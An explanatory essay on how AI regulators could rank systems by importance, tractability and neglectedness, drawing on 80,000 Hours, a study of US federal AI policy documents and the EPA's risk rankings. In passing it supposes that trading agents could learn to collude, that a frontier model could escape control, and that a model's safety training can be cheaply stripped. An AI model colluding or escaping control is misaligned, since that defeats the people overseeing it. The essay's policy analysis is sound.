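*importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra unit of effort*

For a regulator, the good done is the harm it prevents, and a unit of effort might be one inspector's work for a year. Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is broader than severity because it covers all the harm a complete solution would prevent. It is therefore close to the combined expected harm of every system that contributes to the problem.

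*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation used to score tractability by qualitative judgement but now asks what share of a problem people would solve by doubling the effort going into it.

The third ratio depends only on current effort. One more inspector is a 50% increase for a team of two but a 1% increase for a team of a hundred. Importance already accounts for a problem's size, so "neglected" here does not have its everyday meaning of getting too little effort for that size. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) prefers "uncrowdedness" because some people call a problem neglected when they mean it deserves more resources.

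### Tenant screening before hospital attacks

Suppose a regulator can hire one more inspector. Criminals are using AI to attack hospitals' computers, which can kill patients, and landlords' screening software is wrongly rejecting tenants. The figures are invented, and both kinds of harm are measured in euros.

| | Attacks on hospitals | Tenant-screening errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | €100 million | €20 million |
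| Importance: harm prevented per 1% of the problem solved | €1 million | €200,000 |
| Current staff | 50 | 5 |
| Share of the problem that doubling the staff would solve | 5% | 20% |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% more staff | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Neglectedness: increase in staff from one more inspector | 2% | 20% |
| Harm prevented per extra inspector | €100,000 | €800,000 |

The hospital attacks are more severe and are expected to do five times as much harm. But tenant screening is four times as tractable and ten times as neglected, so an extra inspector would prevent eight times as much harm there. Doubling the hospital team would take fifty more people and prevent €5 million of harm a year, while doubling the tenant screening team would take only five and prevent €4 million.

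Hospital attacks should still have the larger team. If every doubling of a team solves the same share of its problem, tenant screening comes first only until it has 40 staff, when an extra inspector would do as much good in either team. A regulator that could reassign all 55 people would put about 31 on hospital attacks and 24 on tenant screening. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, hospital attacks have the higher absolute priority because they deserve more effort in total, while tenant screening has the higher marginal priority because the next inspector should go there. An agency filling one post needs to know the marginal priority, but a parliament designing a new agency needs to know the absolute one.

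An eightfold difference would also be a close call by 80,000 Hours' standards. It scores problems on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so an eightfold difference is about 1.8 points. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only at four points, a factor of 100. A regulator can be somewhat more confident than that if it knows how many people already work on each problem, but it would still be guessing what a larger team could achieve.

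### Why does nobody work on it?

A problem may get little attention because nothing works against it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a world in which all funders share the same values, are well informed and always fund what does the most good. They would keep moving money until an extra dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. A newcomer could then learn nothing from how little money a funded cause received, and causes with no money would be the worst choices. Real funders are less consistent, but they often know things a newcomer doesn't.

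In AI governance too, if no safety institute tests for a danger, staff may have overlooked it, or they may have spent a year looking for a reliable test without finding one. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* describes assessing adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejecting it because there seemed to be no organisations to fund.

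80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it, but thinks such reasons are common. Its main example is that society undervalues the interests of future generations. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* similarly recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do.

Some harms from AI may be neglected even though they are easy to fix. For example, benefit claimants' complaints about errors rarely reach the news, so officials may overlook them. A regulator can ask other agencies whether they have worked on a problem and why they stopped. If they gave up because no method worked, the regulator should lower its estimate of tractability. If they never looked, neglect is a much better sign that new work would help.

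### Does each extra inspector achieve less?

Giving priority to neglected problems makes most sense if returns diminish, meaning that each addition to a team achieves less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a new goldfield, where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and later ones have to dig. In an essay on research funding, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns":

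*progress = a constant × log(effort) + another constant*

Under this rule, every doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. The essay notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly steady while spending on them has grown exponentially, as the rule predicts. In the tenant-screening example, the first extra inspector would prevent about €1.05 million of harm and the fifth about €610,000, so the table gives an average of €800,000.

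But some work achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain size. Another commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of Covid vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Politics can work the same way, since a bill fails whether it is one vote short of a majority or fifty.

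80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas, and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation. This is only partly reassuring, because a regulator is a single organisation. If testing an advanced model takes a team of eight specialists, a regulator that assigns one specialist to each of eight neglected problems may not complete any tests. It should therefore compare what whole teams could achieve, not only what one more person would add. The logarithmic rule may also not apply to much of AI governance, which is still close to its start. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower.

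If returns are roughly logarithmic, the tractability of most problems should be within a factor of 100 of each other, a narrower range than people often assume. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if people double the effort. For a problem that is a tenth as tractable, people would have to double the effort ten times, to about 1,000 times the original level, to get the same chance. Few solvable problems are that hard. For a problem that is ten times as tractable, a single doubling would be almost certain to succeed, and such easy opportunities are rare.

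If this is right, a rough estimate of tractability is often enough, since importance and neglectedness can vary by much more. But there are exceptions. Nobody knows how to begin research on teleportation, for example, so doubling the budget would achieve nothing. A regulator with no legal power over a system is in a similar position.

### Overlapping factors and wasted effort

The three factors are easy to count twice. Suppose an official estimates that an extra inspector on tenant screening would prevent €800,000 of harm because nobody has fixed the obvious errors yet. That figure already reflects how neglected the problem is. If the official then multiplies it by ten because the screening team is a tenth the size of the hospital team, the result of €8 million is ten times too high.

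How a problem is defined can also distort the result. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look better than a broad one, such as global health. The distortion is worse if someone defines the problem broadly for one factor and narrowly for another. For example, an official might count the harm from all tenant-screening software but only the staff who inspect one company's product.

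Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, notes that the product of the three factors equals expected value under certain idealised definitions. But he thinks these definitions stop the factors from being rules of thumb and probably don't match how people use them. He also argues that the value of extra money depends on the scale and shape of the curve of diminishing returns, so an extra dollar can achieve much more on one problem than on another with the same budget.

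Effort is also not always useful. A count of investigations into Robodebt would have included the Ombudsman's mistaken 2017 report, making the scheme look less neglected than it was. The forum post *tlevin's quick takes* notes that people often use existing resources badly, so a crowded field may still have easy opportunities. tlevin proposes estimating directly what extra effort would achieve now. MacAskill keeps neglectedness as a factor but asks how well people are using the existing resources.

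Defenders of the framework reply that the direct estimate is usually too hard to make, so it helps to break it into parts. An official may not know how much harm an extra inspector would prevent, but may still know how many inspectors there are and roughly how much harm the systems do. 80,000 Hours accepts that a direct comparison is sensible when there is good data on what past measures achieved. A regulator could therefore use the three factors to draw up a shortlist, then directly estimate what a specific project would achieve on each problem listed.

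### What makes an AI system tractable for a regulator?

For a regulator, tractability depends heavily on law and on who controls the system. Four conditions matter most:

- **Legal authority:** the regulator can demand information and order changes.
- **An identifiable provider:** there is a person or company that has to respond.
- **Control over the system:** the provider can correct it or withdraw it from use.
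- **Evidence that a measure works:** tests or past cases suggest that the measure will reduce the harm.

Grok met the first three conditions, since regulators had powers over X and X could change the chatbot for everyone at once. Many fake-nude websites are much less tractable because their operators are hard to find and can move the sites to new web addresses. If one condition is not met at all, extra staff may achieve nothing until somebody changes the law or finds another way to intervene.

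Regulators need evidence because they can have full control over a system and still order the wrong change. A warning label on a companion chatbot is easy to require, but it won't reduce harm if lonely teenagers ignore it. MacAskill's account of tractability also includes how easily people can tell whether they are making progress. By that standard, wrongful benefit debts are more tractable than a slow loss of trust in elections, because an agency can count the debts before and after a correction.

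Openly released models are a hard case because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the developer can delete only the official copy. Suppose a new safeguard would prevent 60% of a model's expected harm if every user had it. If updated copies account for only a tenth of use, and harm is spread evenly across all use, the safeguard prevents 6%. It may prevent less, because people who want to misuse the model have the most reason to keep the old version.

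A regulator therefore has much more influence over an open model before its release than afterwards. After release, it can still, for example, ask the websites that host copies to remove them or regulate products built on the model. It can also reduce the damage from misuse, for example by helping hospitals protect their computers. Open release makes one of the four conditions easier to meet, because independent researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission. They may find evidence about its dangers that the developer of a closed model could have kept private.

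The AI Act's national security exemption removes legal authority instead. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Such a system may have an obvious provider and be easy to change, but a regulator that relies on the AI Act can do nothing about it, and more staff would not help. The exemption does not show that the system is safe or that its problems are hard to solve. A parliamentary committee or a court may have power over the same system, so tractability depends on both the system and who is trying to act.

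The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under the Act's recitals, the rules apply if a system also has a civilian or law-enforcement use. For example, they would cover a face-matching program that an intelligence service shares with the police. Regulators therefore have a reason to check how agencies use systems they describe as exempt.

Using tractability as a criterion can also create bad incentives. If regulators avoid systems they can't withdraw from use, developers who want less scrutiny have a reason to release their models openly, and agencies have a reason to describe their software as national security tools. Regulators can reduce these incentives by examining models before release. They can also ask legislators for powers they lack, because low tractability may be as good a reason to change the law as it is not to send more inspectors.

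### Measuring neglect in American policy

The best measure of neglect would be the staff and money that go to each problem, but government budgets rarely show this. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. All had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. In an earlier project, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored how well each document covered 14 sectors of the economy and 24 types of risk. It rated coverage of each topic as absent, minimal (a few sentences at most) or good, which required specific governance measures.

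Hung and colleagues used these scores to calculate two quantities:

*breadth = documents that mention the topic ÷ all 684 documents*

*depth = documents with good coverage of the topic ÷ documents that mention it*

The results varied widely. Here are four of the sectors and three of the risks:

| Topic | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
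| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 11% |

A sector with little coverage is not necessarily neglected, because AI may pose little danger there. Hung and colleagues therefore compared coverage with ratings from the Delphi study of 272 experts, who had also judged how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the sector's share of the documents about that risk:

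*attention divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector*

For example, experts rated finance 5 out of 5 for vulnerability to fraud, scams and manipulation, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents about that risk mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

To get one score per sector, the researchers squared its 24 divergences, averaged the squares and took the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight. If there were only two risks, a sector with divergences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 would score about 0.64, although both average 0.5. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector with far more coverage than its rating suggests would get a high score too. That matters little in this study because most of the divergences are positive.

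A second score, the integrated governance divergence, also takes depth into account. It replaces the sector's share with:

*coverage = √(share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth*

If none of the fraud documents that mention finance covered it in detail, coverage would be √(0.2 × 0.1), or 0.14, and the divergence would rise from 0.8 to 0.86. If half of them did, coverage would be 0.33 and the divergence would fall to 0.67.

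Finance had the largest gap when the researchers considered breadth alone, even when they left out AI welfare, a risk that none of the documents mention. When they included depth, finance and health care had the largest gaps. Experts gave finance a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents in any broad area of risk mention finance. Public administration had one of the smallest gaps in breadth.

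These scores show where written attention and expert concern differ, but not how much protection people have. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. A bank that uses a model to approve loans still has to obey lending and discrimination laws, and a hospital has to obey patient-safety rules. Finance and health care are heavily regulated, so the study may overstate neglect more in those sectors than in others. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this but think the gaps still deserve attention, because general rules may not fully address problems such as decisions that nobody can explain.

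The study also counts a bill that never passed as much as a law in force, and a narrow bill as much as a major executive order. It omits state laws, and it credits a detailed rule for depth even if nobody enforces it. These counts measure what officials write about, whereas neglectedness in the three-ratio formula depends on how much work people do. A regulator could respond to the finance result by asking how many people at the financial agencies can examine a lending model, and whether existing law lets them do so.

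Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI agents interact, are more clearly neglected. Trading agents could learn to collude, for example, or one agent's mistake could spread to many others. Experts agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to these risks, but only nine documents mention them and one covers them in detail. General laws on fraud or competition may apply to some cases, though it is often unclear who is responsible when agents from different companies cause harm together.

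That uncertainty may also explain the neglect. Hung and colleagues found that coverage tends to be thin where harms are complex or indirect, or where nobody is clearly responsible, and such problems are often less tractable too. The scarcity of detailed rules on multi-agent risks therefore doesn't mean that a new one would work. 80,000 Hours argues that exploring a new problem has value in itself, since the problem may prove more solvable than people thought. Several of the enacted texts in the study took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days, so a small team that began now to test how agents interact could have results before legislators finish a bill.

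## What order results when the criteria are combined?

Each criterion puts AI systems in a different order, so a regulator that wants to use several has to combine them. The table below gives the five example systems illustrative scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest reason to address a system first. Severity is the worst harm a system could plausibly do, however unlikely, and growth is the increase in its number of users.

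| Criterion | Mass-market chatbot | Companion chatbot | Biological design tool | Benefit-fraud scoring | Unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2: familiar product | 3: known method, new use | 4: designs that earlier software could not produce | 1: agencies have scored claimants for years | 5: abilities no earlier model had |
| Prominence | 5: constantly in the news | 4: lawsuits and new laws | 2: occasional stories about bioweapons | 1: errors rarely reach the news | 2: known mainly from leaks and breaches |
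| Reach | 5: hundreds of millions | 4: tens of millions | 2: a few thousand specialists | 1: a few hundred officials | 2: the developer's staff |
| Growth in users | 4: still gaining users | 2: slower since the age limits | 3: AI agents are making it easier to use | 1: same officials every year | 1: no outside users |
| Severity | 3: mostly minor harm, to very many people | 4: families link it to suicides | 5: could contribute to an epidemic | 4: ruinous debts for thousands | 5: could escape control or attack vital systems |
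| Tractability | 4: provider can change it for everyone | 4: the same, and new laws apply | 2: nobody can recall open copies | 5: agency can correct it and count errors | 3: known developer, but few legal powers before release |
| Neglectedness | 1: many regulators watch it | 2: at least twelve states have laws | 4: few tools have safeguards | 5: independent audits are rare | 3: developer tests it, but outsiders seldom can |

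The mass-market chatbot and the fraud-scoring system vary most in rank across the criteria. The mass-market chatbot ranks first on prominence, reach and growth but last on severity and neglectedness. The fraud-scoring system ranks last or joint last on the first four criteria and first on tractability and neglectedness. The companion chatbot's rank varies least and is never first or last.

Some of these rankings depend on how the criterion is defined. If growth meant growth in ability, the unreleased model would move from joint last to first.

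### Four ways to combine the scores

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A product multiplies the scores together. A third rule ranks systems by severity and uses the total of the other scores only to break ties.

The fourth rule comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for deciding who may use which AI systems. It assigns each system to one of three tiers, from open access for learning to vetted access for the most powerful models. Regulators would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The system then goes into the highest tier that any of these four indicates:

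*tier = the highest of (capability tier, autonomy tier, domain tier, usage and safety tier)*

Applied to the scores above, with a 5 on any criterion enough for the top tier, the four rules give these orders:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | Mass-market chatbot (24) | Companion (23) | Biological tool (22) | Unreleased model (21) | Fraud scoring (18) |
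| Sum, severity counted four times | Biological tool (37) | Unreleased model (36) | Companion (35) | Mass-market chatbot (33) | Fraud scoring (30) |
| Product | Companion (3,072) | Mass-market chatbot (2,400) | Biological tool (1,920) | Unreleased model (900) | Fraud scoring (100) |
| Severity first | Biological tool | Unreleased model | Companion | Fraud scoring | Mass-market chatbot |
| Highest tier | All except the companion, tied | | | | Companion |

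With equal weights, the mass-market chatbot ranks first because the sum counts its popularity three times. It gets 14 of its 24 points from prominence, reach and growth in users, which tend to rise together. Without those three criteria, it would be last with 10 points, and the unreleased model would be first with 16. A regulator that adds up scores should therefore check whether several criteria measure nearly the same thing.

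Multiplying the scores is the rule most likely to hide a catastrophic risk behind low scores on other criteria. The unreleased model has the maximum severity score but ranks fourth because it scores 1 for growth and 2 for both prominence and reach. To overtake the companion chatbot, it would need a severity score of more than 17, and the scale stops at 5. Doubling every system's severity score wouldn't change the order, because every product would double too. To give severity more weight, the rule has to raise it to a power, such as by squaring it.

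An equal-weight sum hides the same risk, though less thoroughly. Part of the problem is that the five-point scale is too narrow. On a logarithmic scale like the one 80,000 Hours uses, two points represent a factor of ten, and adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Scores from 1 to 5 on such a scale cover only a factor of 100, and an epidemic could easily do more than 100 times as much harm as a faulty benefits program.

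Ranking by severity first ensures that a catastrophic risk isn't overlooked, but it lets a small difference in severity outweigh all the other criteria. A regulator would always start with the biological tool, even if its staff could do nothing about that tool but could correct the fraud-scoring system in a month.

The highest-tier rule puts too many systems at the top. Four of the five score a 5 on at least one criterion, and if a 4 were enough, all five would be in the top tier. This is less of a problem for the rule's original purpose, because many systems can be under the strictest access conditions at once, while only one can be next in line for testing. Toh and Jain also consider only dangers, so a system can't reach their top tier by being famous or easy to correct. Their list of high-consequence domains includes biological design, defence, aviation and financial markets, but not welfare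 benefits, so a fraud-scoring system might end up in a low tier.

### Changing one uncertain score

The most disputed score in the table is probably the biological design tool's severity, because experts disagree about how much such tools add to what an attacker can already do. Suppose new evidence shows that the tool adds little, and its score falls from 5 to 3:

| Rule | Place with severity 5 | Place with severity 3 |
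|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | Third | Fourth |
| Sum, severity counted four times | First | Last |
| Product | Third | Third |
| Severity first | First | Last |
| Highest tier | Joint first | Joint last |

Only the product keeps the tool at the same rank, but this isn't a reason to prefer the product. The other scores affect the product so much here that even a large change in severity doesn't change the tool's rank.

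Expert surveys can be similarly sensitive. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions in their severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line they use to compare chances of catastrophe.

If one contested score can move a system from first to last, the regulator should usually find out more about that score next. Investigating a system is different work from restricting it and needs a separate ranking.

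### One list for investigation, another for intervention

A regulator can keep one list of systems to investigate and another of systems to restrict or correct. Novelty, growth and uncertainty are reasons to investigate a system, because they suggest that existing estimates of its harm are poor or will soon be out of date. Severity, tractability and neglectedness determine how much harm an intervention would prevent, so they are reasons to restrict or correct a system.

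It makes sense to add the scores on the investigation list, since a system can deserve a closer look for any one of these reasons. Multiplying makes more sense on the intervention list, because an intervention that can't work prevents nothing, however severe the harm. In the next table, "growth" means growth in users or ability, whichever is faster, and the uncertainty scores are again illustrative.

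| System | Investigation: novelty + growth + uncertainty | Intervention: severity × tractability × neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 |
| Biological design tool | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 |
| Mass-market chatbot | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 |
| Companion chatbot | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 |
| Benefit-fraud scoring | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 |

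Fraud scoring is last on the investigation list and first on the intervention list. The two most dangerous systems come first and second for investigation, where low tractability no longer lowers their rank. A regulator could test the biological tool this year while asking legislators for the powers it would need to act on the result.

Separate lists also make crude first filters such as training compute more useful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 10^24 FLOP threshold as the most cautious choice, but one that may burden developers unnecessarily. That burden is much smaller if crossing the threshold leads only to a request for documents.

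Adding up the scores still doesn't stop new systems from taking up all the investigation time. If nobody had ever audited the fraud-scoring system, it would score 5 for uncertainty but only 7 in total, and would still come last. A better test is whether the information would be worth the resources needed to get it.

### When should investigation come first?

As in the earlier comparison of an old and a new system, a test is worth what it saves by changing the regulator's decision:

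*value of a test = expected cost of deciding without the test − expected cost of deciding after it*

Suppose a companion chatbot has a 60% chance of doing €12 million of harm over the next year and a 40% chance of doing €1 million. A redesign would cost €4 million and prevent all the harm from then on. Doing nothing has an expected cost of €7.6 million, so without a test the regulator should order the redesign. With an instant and perfectly reliable test, the regulator could order the redesign only in the €12 million case, which would reduce the expected cost from €4 million to €2.8 million. The test is therefore worth up to €1.2 million.

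Real tests take time, and the harm continues while they run. If the test takes one month, the expected cost for the year is about €3.4 million, including the harm done during the test, which is still less than if the regulator orders the redesign at once. If the test takes three months, the expected cost is €4.6 million, so the regulator should order the redesign at once. The two choices have the same expected cost if the test takes two months, before counting the price of the test itself.

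A temporary restriction can reduce the harm a system does while regulators investigate it. Toh and Jain propose that regulators provisionally move a system up a tier if its developer has not shown it is safe. This gives the developer a reason to supply evidence quickly. But it could keep a useful product from people for months because a small company can't afford the tests.

The argument for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report to the US Environmental Protection Agency by its Science Advisory Board of outside experts, applied this argument to widespread and long-lasting environmental damage and compared early action to "a kind of insurance premium". The argument also applies when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

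### How the EPA ranked its problems

The EPA had tried a formal ranking three years earlier. In 1986 its head asked about 75 senior managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might address. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), covered 31 problems, including radon (a radioactive gas that collects in houses), hazardous waste sites and pesticide residues on food.

Morgenstern (1987), who directed the EPA's policy analysis office, describes how the agency ranked environmental problems in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Four groups worked for about nine months, each on one type of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and losses of welfare such as damaged materials or poor visibility. Each group ranked the problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. The EPA did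 not decide which type of risk mattered most or combine the four rankings into one.

The groups had less data than they expected and had to rely heavily on judgement. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. The 30 could have been the worst of them, or only a small part of the problem.

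None of the 31 problems ranked high on all four types of risk, and none ranked low on all four. The rankings also differed widely from the agency's own priorities, which were much closer to public opinion:

| Problem | Risk according to EPA experts | Public concern in polls | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
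| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

This gap did not prove that the EPA was spending its money badly. Some risks were low because the agency had spent years controlling them. Morgenstern says that cutting programmes to control industrial water pollution, for example, could have brought the risk back. But the risks from waste sites appeared low even without much past effort.

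The study also left out how easily the agency could reduce each risk. Morgenstern still suspected, assuming diminishing returns, that money should move towards the neglected problems, but the EPA had not done the analysis to confirm this.

Experts in the Delphi study of AI risks rated each risk twice, the second time assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic measures against it. Under that assumption, the number of risks with a catastrophe probability of more than 10% fell from 18 to five, according to Saeri and colleagues. False information and competition between developers had been among the five most severe risks, but both fell below 10%. Environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, had not been in the top five but stayed above 10%. These ratings are opinions, but they give a regulator some idea of which risks are hardest to reduce.

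### What changed afterwards

The 1990 review by 39 outside experts praised the EPA for making the comparison but found serious flaws in the list. Some of the 31 entries were pollutants, others were sources of pollution, and others were groups of people, such as workers. The list followed the agency's existing programmes, so it omitted the loss of natural habitats, which no programme covered. The EPA Science Advisory Board thought most categories were too broad to compare rigorously. Its specialists on human health doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available, and only identified some risks that seemed relatively high.

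An AI regulator could make the same mistake by listing "chatbots", "deepfakes" and "children" as three separate priorities. It might count the harm from a companion chatbot twice, under "chatbots" and "children", and leave out a system that its existing programmes don't cover.

The review recommended that the EPA direct its efforts to wherever it could reduce risk most, and use whatever discretion it had over its budget to do so. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that this discretion was small because about a dozen separate laws set the agency's duties. The EPA could move up to $1 million between parts of its programmes without formal approval from Congress, but larger changes were harder. It had begun to assess how each proposed budget change would affect risk.

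By 2000 the rankings had influenced much of the EPA's work but did not determine it. McGartland (2000), in *Testimony of Dr. Al McGartland*, told the Senate that the agency used comparisons of risk in planning, research budgets and the choice of 33 air pollutants to target in cities. It had also spent about $1 million a year during the 1990s helping states, tribes and local governments make their own comparisons. Gutenson, in *Comparative Risk*, reports that almost forty of them had started or finished one. But McGartland said that the EPA would probably never apply such rankings mechanically, because it also had to consider legal deadlines, costs, fairness and the concerns of local communities.

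Congress did not make the approach compulsory either. Some bills in the mid-1990s would have required agencies to base their budgets on risk, but later versions dropped or changed those provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Risk and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. People who wanted to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections used *Unfinished Business* to argue their case, which shows that an agency can't control how others use a ranking it publishes to improve its own decisions.

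The rankings changed which questions EPA officials asked, but the agency's experience suggests that a ranking has little effect on spending if the law already fixes where the money goes. None of this shows whether the rankings made Americans safer, because that would require an estimate of what the EPA would have done without them.

### Do expert rankings hide value judgements?

Comparing a cancer risk with damage to a river requires a decision about what matters, and expertise in toxicology doesn't settle it. Critics worry that a ranking presents such decisions as scientific findings. Robin Shifrin describes "risk based budgeting" as an attempt to translate political arguments about spending into the language of science. Citizens who can argue about a budget may feel unqualified to dispute a risk score.

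The scores for the five AI systems involve similar judgements. Giving the companion chatbot and the fraud-scoring system the same severity score treats the suicides of some young people as about as bad as ruinous debts for thousands of families. Many people would disagree, some because they think the suicides are worse and others because they think the debts are.

The experts who reviewed the EPA's work accepted much of this objection. They asked whether a risk to infants is worse than a risk to old people, and wrote that subjective values "always will — and should" influence such rankings. The EPA Science Advisory Board also noted that public fears often reflect concerns about justice and equity, so scientific understanding should not be the only basis for policy.

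The best defence of a formal ranking is that a regulator without one makes the same value judgements, but nobody can see them. The EPA was already prioritising waste sites over indoor air before anyone compared the two. A written ranking at least gives critics a specific score to dispute. The book *Worst Things First* describes how making these choices explicit caused controversy, and how the debate revealed limits of risk assessment.

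This reply works only if the ranking shows where judgements were made. The four separate EPA rankings did this better than a single total would have, because readers could see that global warming ranked high for ecosystems and low for health. Better procedures may also help. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck note in *Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that most ranking exercises had been done with little attention to method, so some complaints about rankings may apply only to those done carelessly.

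### Gaming the criteria

Once a regulator publishes its criteria, companies and agencies have a reason to score low on them. Under the product rule, they need to lower only one score to reduce a system's priority. If the owner of a companion chatbot split it into several smaller brands and its reach score fell from 4 to 2, the product of its scores would halve. The highest-tier rule is the hardest to game because the owner would have to lower every score that puts the system in its tier.

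Compute thresholds are easy to stay below. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, which adapts a model through further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original. That is far below the European Commission's one-third threshold for treating a modified model as new, but fine-tuning can still change a model in important ways. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200.

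Toh and Jain offer a partial solution to false descriptions. In their scheme, a developer's claim that a system is for education can't lower its tier if tests show dangerous capabilities. Training compute can raise a model's tier but never lower it.

Random checks would make it riskier to stay just below a threshold. Suppose 50 systems are slightly below it and the regulator tests five at random each year. A developer whose system stayed there for three years would have a 27% chance of being tested at least once. Unlike secret criteria, random checks let honest developers know the rules.

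### When to revise the ranking

When a developer releases a frontier model as a mass-market chatbot, the model's prominence, reach and growth scores all change that day. Its tractability changes too if the developer publishes the weights. A ranking that the regulator updates every January could therefore be wrong for eleven months.

Revising the order too often can keep staff from ever finishing a test, for example if a thorough test takes four months and the regulator reorders its work every three. The regulator would do better to update the order after important events, such as a release, a serious incident or a failed audit, and to let staff finish the tests they have started unless there is an emergency.

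The criteria and thresholds need their own, less frequent review. Bommasani and colleagues want thresholds to be flexible and easy to update because the technology changes quickly. The EPA's experience suggests that the review should cover existing work as well as new proposals. Morgenstern complained that the agency usually debated small increases or cuts to a programme without asking whether the whole programme was still worth its budget. An annual review of the criteria and a full comparison of all programmes every few years would address both problems, though no evidence establishes the exact intervals.

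### Who should set the weights?

Toh and Jain consider three options for who should assign systems to tiers. Developers could do it quickly, but nobody would have verified their decisions. Legislators and regulators could set thresholds with more authority, but slowly and crudely. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute.

Such a body is well placed to score a system's capabilities, but it is a moral rather than technical question how many wrongful benefit debts should count as much as one death. Developers have too much commercial interest in the result to set either the scores or the weights. Experts in the Delphi study also judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and public authorities to be the most responsible for addressing them.

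That leaves elected legislators to set priorities, but they can also do it badly. Morgenstern writes that Congress gave the EPA more duties than it could fulfil and no guidance on which to put first. When the agency missed a deadline, Congress did not accept more important work as a reason. A parliament that weights the criteria for AI must therefore also accept that some systems will wait.

Some disagreements about weights may not need to be settled, because they don't affect the order. Fraud scoring comes first on the intervention list when severity is raised to any whole-number power from one to four, and the unreleased model overtakes it only at the fifth. People who accept the scores but disagree about how much severity should matter could therefore still agree on where to intervene first.
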